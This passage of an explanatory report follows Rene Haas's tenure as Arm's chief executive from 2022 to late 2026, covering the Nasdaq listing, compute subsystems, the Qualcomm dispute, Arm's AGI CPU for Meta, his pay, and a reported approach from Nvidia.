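He also had to deal with Arm China, a joint venture with Chinese investors. Its board had fired the chief executive, Allen Wu, in 2020, but Wu refused to leave and was still running it. Haas, who had worked in China for part of his time at Arm, said the end of the Nvidia deal gave Arm "a little bit of clear air to resolve that situation". SoftBank wanted to list Arm by the end of March 2023, which gave him less than 14 months.

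## What has he done as chief executive since 2022?

In his first four years as chief executive, Haas took Arm back to the stock market and raised its annual revenue by more than 80%. In March 2026, he announced that Arm would sell its own chip, which puts it in competition with some of its largest customers.

### The first months

Three senior executives left within weeks of his appointment. In March 2022 Arm told employees that it would cut 12% to 15% of its staff, up to about 1,000 jobs, mostly in Britain and the United States. Haas needed to lower costs before Arm's stock market listing.

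The workforce soon grew again. Arm employed an average of 9,024 people in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). That is about 50% more than in March 2018, at the height of the hiring under SoftBank.

The stand-off at Arm China ended in April 2022, when the local authorities registered a replacement for Allen Wu. That removed one of the larger obstacles to a listing.

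### The return to the stock market

Arm listed on Nasdaq in New York on 14 September 2023, about six months after SoftBank's target of March 2023. The price of $51 a share valued Arm at about $54.5 billion. SoftBank sold roughly a tenth of the company and kept the proceeds of almost $4.9 billion. The British government and the London Stock Exchange had campaigned for a London listing, as City AM's *Arm chief nets £55m after blockbuster New York float* reports, but Arm listed only in New York.

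The price was well above the $32 billion SoftBank had paid and the $40 billion Nvidia had offered, but it soon looked low. City AM later put the shares at around $120 and the company at $126 billion. Arm's sales had not doubled in that time, but investors were paying more for companies they expected to gain from AI. Haas benefited from this, as did most of the chip industry.

### Compute subsystems

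Haas's main change to what Arm licenses was the compute subsystem. Arm used to sell the parts of a chip design separately, and the customer's engineers had to connect them and check that they worked together. A compute subsystem is a large block of these parts that Arm has already connected and tested. Haas told Thompson in *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips* that it contains about 95% of the licensed designs on a chip. The customer still has to add the circuits that connect the processor to memory and other devices.

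He compared the old method to building a Lego Statue of Liberty from loose bricks and the new one to buying the boxed set. According to Haas, some customers say it saves them a year, and others say a year and a half. He also recalled a senior engineer at Compaq, a computer maker he worked with in the 1990s, who was "all about differentiation, but there needs to be a difference". A customer wastes time building its own version if it would perform no better than Arm's.

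Arm charges a higher royalty for a subsystem because it has done more of the work. In the invented example of a $20 chip with a 2% royalty, Arm earned $20 million on 50 million chips. If a subsystem let it charge 4%, it would earn $40 million on the same number, and the customer might still benefit overall because it would need fewer engineers and could sell the chip a year earlier.

Before the listing, investors asked whether customers would resent Arm for taking over their work. Haas answered that customers would buy subsystems if they benefited and wouldn't otherwise. Sales so far support his answer. By February 2026 Arm had sold 21 subsystem licences to 12 companies, and five customers were shipping chips. Some of those licences were for phones, although Haas had heard that phone engineers were too skilled to need the help.

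### Revenue since 2022

Arm earned about $2.67 billion from licences and royalties in the year to March 2022, which ended less than two months after Haas took over. In the year to March 2026, its revenue was $4.92 billion, an increase of 84%, or between 16% and 17% a year.

Arm attributes its latest royalty growth to subsystems and to Armv9, the newest version of its instruction set, both of which have higher royalty rates. Arm introduced Armv9 in 2021, when Haas ran the division that designed it, so he can fairly claim credit for both.

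Arm's costs rose 33% in the year to March 2026, partly because it was hiring people to develop its own chip, while revenue rose 23%. Profit before tax still increased, from $756 million to $960 million. Arm also depends on a few customers. The five largest, which include Arm China and SoftBank, supplied about 57% of revenue. Because SoftBank controls Arm, revenue from it is weaker evidence of demand than revenue from an unrelated company.

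### The dispute with Qualcomm

Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, is one of Arm's most important customers. In 2021 Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up that was designing its own CPUs under an Arm licence. Arm argued that the licence couldn't pass to a new owner without its consent. In August 2022, six months after Haas became chief executive, Arm sued both companies and asked the court to order them to destroy Nuvia's designs. Qualcomm replied that its own Arm licence covered the designs.

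The case was largely about royalties. Nuvia had agreed to pay higher rates than Qualcomm did, and Arm generally earns less from a customer that designs its own CPUs than from one that uses Arm's. In October 2024 Arm gave notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's licence, but it later withdrew the notice.

Arm has mostly lost in court. In December 2024 a Delaware jury found that Qualcomm's licence covered the chips, but couldn't agree on whether Nuvia had broken its own licence. In September 2025 the judge decided that question in Qualcomm's favour, and Arm said it would appeal. Qualcomm has also sued Arm, accusing it of withholding technical material owed under the licence. In its May 2026 annual report, Arm still listed the lawsuits with Qualcomm and Nuvia as pending.

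### Selling a chip

Arm announced its first chip, the AGI CPU, on 24 March 2026. It is a general-purpose processor for data centres, although its name suggests artificial general intelligence. It has 136 cores, each able to run a separate job. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, and the chip's first customer is Meta, the owner of Facebook.

Haas told Thompson that the project began as an ordinary sale. Meta was considering buying a compute subsystem for its own chip, but around the middle of 2025 it asked Arm to build the whole chip instead. Meta had many other chips in development and apparently saw little to gain from finishing this one itself. It also agreed that Arm could sell the chip to anyone else.

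His date is probably too late. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Arm planned to make its own chip and had signed up Meta. The two companies may have settled the details in the middle of the year, but the idea was further along by then than Haas suggests. He concedes that Arm had been "musing" about whether this was the right strategy.

Haas bases his commercial argument on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model usually runs on GPUs or similar chips, but CPUs do the work when an agent searches files or runs code. CPUs also schedule the model's output and send it where it needs to go. Haas expects each CPU core to run its own agent, so data centres would need far more cores. Those cores would also need to be efficient, because any electricity the CPUs use is unavailable to the GPUs.

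Haas claims that Arm-based processors do twice as much work per watt as x86 processors. He cited Amazon's figure of "40% to 50%" for its own Arm chips and said that Microsoft, Google and Nvidia report the same. Amazon's figure matches his claim only if it is a reduction in energy, and then only at the top of the range, since halving the energy for a job doubles the work per watt. A 50% increase in work per watt would fall short of his claim. All these companies have an interest in the comparison, but they have also spent heavily on Arm-based servers, which they'd be unlikely to do without real savings.

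Haas also points to companies that want an Arm server chip but can't design one. SAP, the German business software company, runs its programs on Amazon's Arm chips in the cloud, but customers who wanted to run them on Arm chips in their own buildings had nothing to buy, because Amazon doesn't sell its chips separately.

### Competing with customers

Arm's customers opposed Nvidia's 2020 bid for Arm because they didn't want their supplier to belong to a competitor. Arm now competes with its customers itself, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have their own Arm-based server processors. It sees its customers' needs early, sets their licence prices and knows its next designs before they do.

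Haas argues that the market has room for everyone. He says Nvidia built its Vera CPU mainly to keep its GPUs supplied with data, while Meta's AGI CPUs will go into smaller, air-cooled racks that fit in spare space. He would like Amazon to buy the AGI CPU but wouldn't be "heartbroken" if it never did. A company can be both a competitor and a customer, as Google is when it makes its own AI chips and still buys many of Nvidia's.

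These answers address whether the large cloud companies will buy Arm's chip, but not whether Arm will treat them fairly as licensees, which was the complaint against Nvidia. Arm warns in its annual report that customers who see a conflict might withhold their plans, challenge its prices, switch to another instruction set or sue.

There is little sign so far of customers leaving, but it is too early to expect any. Moving software to another instruction set takes years, and Arm will keep earning royalties in the meantime on chips already in development. Haas has not promised to limit Arm's own chips to data centres. When Thompson asked whether Arm would ever sell a smartphone chip, Haas said he didn't know, and that the market was already "pretty well served".

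The chip also exposes Arm to risks it didn't have as a licensing company, such as unsold stock and faulty parts that need replacing. Haas acknowledges this, and points out that he spent most of his career at companies that sold chips and has hired executives from Broadcom, Marvell and Nvidia. His most immediate worry in March was a shortage of memory, which buyers have to find themselves. He said Arm would have forecast higher sales if more memory had been available.

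Haas expects the AGI CPU to bring in $15 billion a year within five years, out of total revenue of $25 billion, according to TechSpot's *Arm faces shareholder backlash over CEO Rene Haas' "excessive" $800 million pay* (2026). That $15 billion is about three times Arm's total revenue in the year to March 2026. A smaller share of it would be profit than with licensing revenue, because Arm has to pay to manufacture every chip it sells, while another copy of a licensed design costs it almost nothing.

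### What he says about AI

Haas's views on AI align closely with Arm's commercial interests. In April 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that AI data centres might use 20% to 25% of US electricity by the end of the decade, up from 4% or less, and that this was hardly sustainable. His remedies are to make processors more efficient and to move more AI work onto phones and other small devices. He also recommended more efficient processors to SoftBank's investors in *Message from Arm CEO* (Haas, 2025). By March 2026, when Arm had a data-centre chip to sell, he was putting more emphasis on the limits of small devices. He told Thompson that as long as AI depends on transformers, the design behind today's language models, most of the work will stay in data centres. He also thought AI spending could pause, but said that nobody could call the next five to ten years a bubble and that it was almost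 nonsensical to call "machines that can think as well as humans" a fad.

Haas has said little about AI safety and less about how governments should regulate AI. The main exception is a late 2023 interview with Bloomberg, in which he said he worried most about people losing control of AI, and that AI systems need an override or some other way to shut them down. He didn't explain who should hold the override or what part a chip designer should play.

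### SoftBank and his pay

Haas has been a director of SoftBank Group since June 2023 and also advises the company, according to Arm's *Notice to ADS Holders* (2026). In April 2026 he became chief executive of SoftBank Group International, which oversees some of SoftBank's subsidiaries. Arm described that job as limited and part-time. He became SoftBank's vice chairman in December. He also joined the board of the drug company AstraZeneca in January 2025.

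These posts give him a conflict of interest whenever Arm does business with SoftBank, its owner and one of its largest customers. His pay raises a similar problem because Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, chairs both Arm's board and the committee that recommends what Haas should earn.

Arm paid Haas $70.1 million in the year of the listing, including a $20 million bonus tied to it. He received $24.5 million and $60.6 million in the next two years. His salary was $1.35 million in each of those years. In the most recent year, $36.6 million of the total came from increases in Arm's share price after it granted him the shares.

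In 2026 Arm proposed awarding Haas a further 425,000 shares, depending entirely on the company's market value. He would earn a quarter of them if Arm reaches $1 trillion by the end of March 2029, another quarter if it reaches $1.5 trillion by the end of March 2030, and the remaining half if it reaches $2 trillion by the end of March 2031. If Arm misses one of the first two targets, those shares carry over to the next. The full award would be worth about $799 million at the final target. Arm also proposed raising the maximum payout on his regular share awards from 125% of the target to 200%.

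ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investors on how to vote, recommended rejecting the plan. ISS objected that such awards are rare in Britain, can pay enormous sums and have unproven benefits, TechSpot reported, and Glass Lewis called the amount excessive. ISS also opposed re-electing Haas and Son because it thought the board wasn't independent enough. Arm defended the plan by saying that it is listed in New York, has mostly American rivals and has a chief executive who lives in California.

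The targets are demanding. Arm was worth around $250 billion in early September, and even the first target required that value to quadruple. But its shares had almost halved since June, when the company was worth close to $500 billion. Haas meets a target if the average share price over any 60 days before the deadline reaches it, so he could earn the shares in a boom that he had little to do with. He would then have to stay two more years to collect them, and their value would fall if the boom ended.

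Shareholders voted on the policy on 9 September. It needed more than half of the votes cast, and SoftBank, which owned 86.4% of Arm, supported it, so it almost certainly passed.

### Nvidia's approach and the agreement to 2033

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after revelations about his private life. The next day the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's board had approached Haas as a possible successor. Reuters' *Nvidia approached Arm CEO Haas to succeed Huang, FT reports* (2026) noted that the newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper added that Haas was one of several candidates and might not be offered the job or might turn it down.

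No one has confirmed the approach. Nvidia's board said it was still choosing a search firm, considered speculation about individuals premature and had not "formally engaged" any candidates, which leaves room for an informal conversation. Arm declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia approaches Arm CEO Haas as employees seek Huang's return, reports say* (2026). Arm's shares fell about 5% that day as investors reacted to the report.

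Haas was a plausible candidate because he had spent seven years at Nvidia and had since run a listed chip company. Shay Boloor, an analyst at Futurum Equities, said that combination was hard to find.

On 23 November, ten days after the report, Arm announced that Haas had agreed to stay through 2033. In a statement included in the announcement, Haas said he was "wholly committed" to the company. The announcement, which TechPowerUp reproduced, gave no pay terms and did not mention Nvidia. The timing suggests that Arm and SoftBank wanted to end the speculation, but they may already have been discussing a longer commitment, since the last shares in the 2026 award vest in April 2033.
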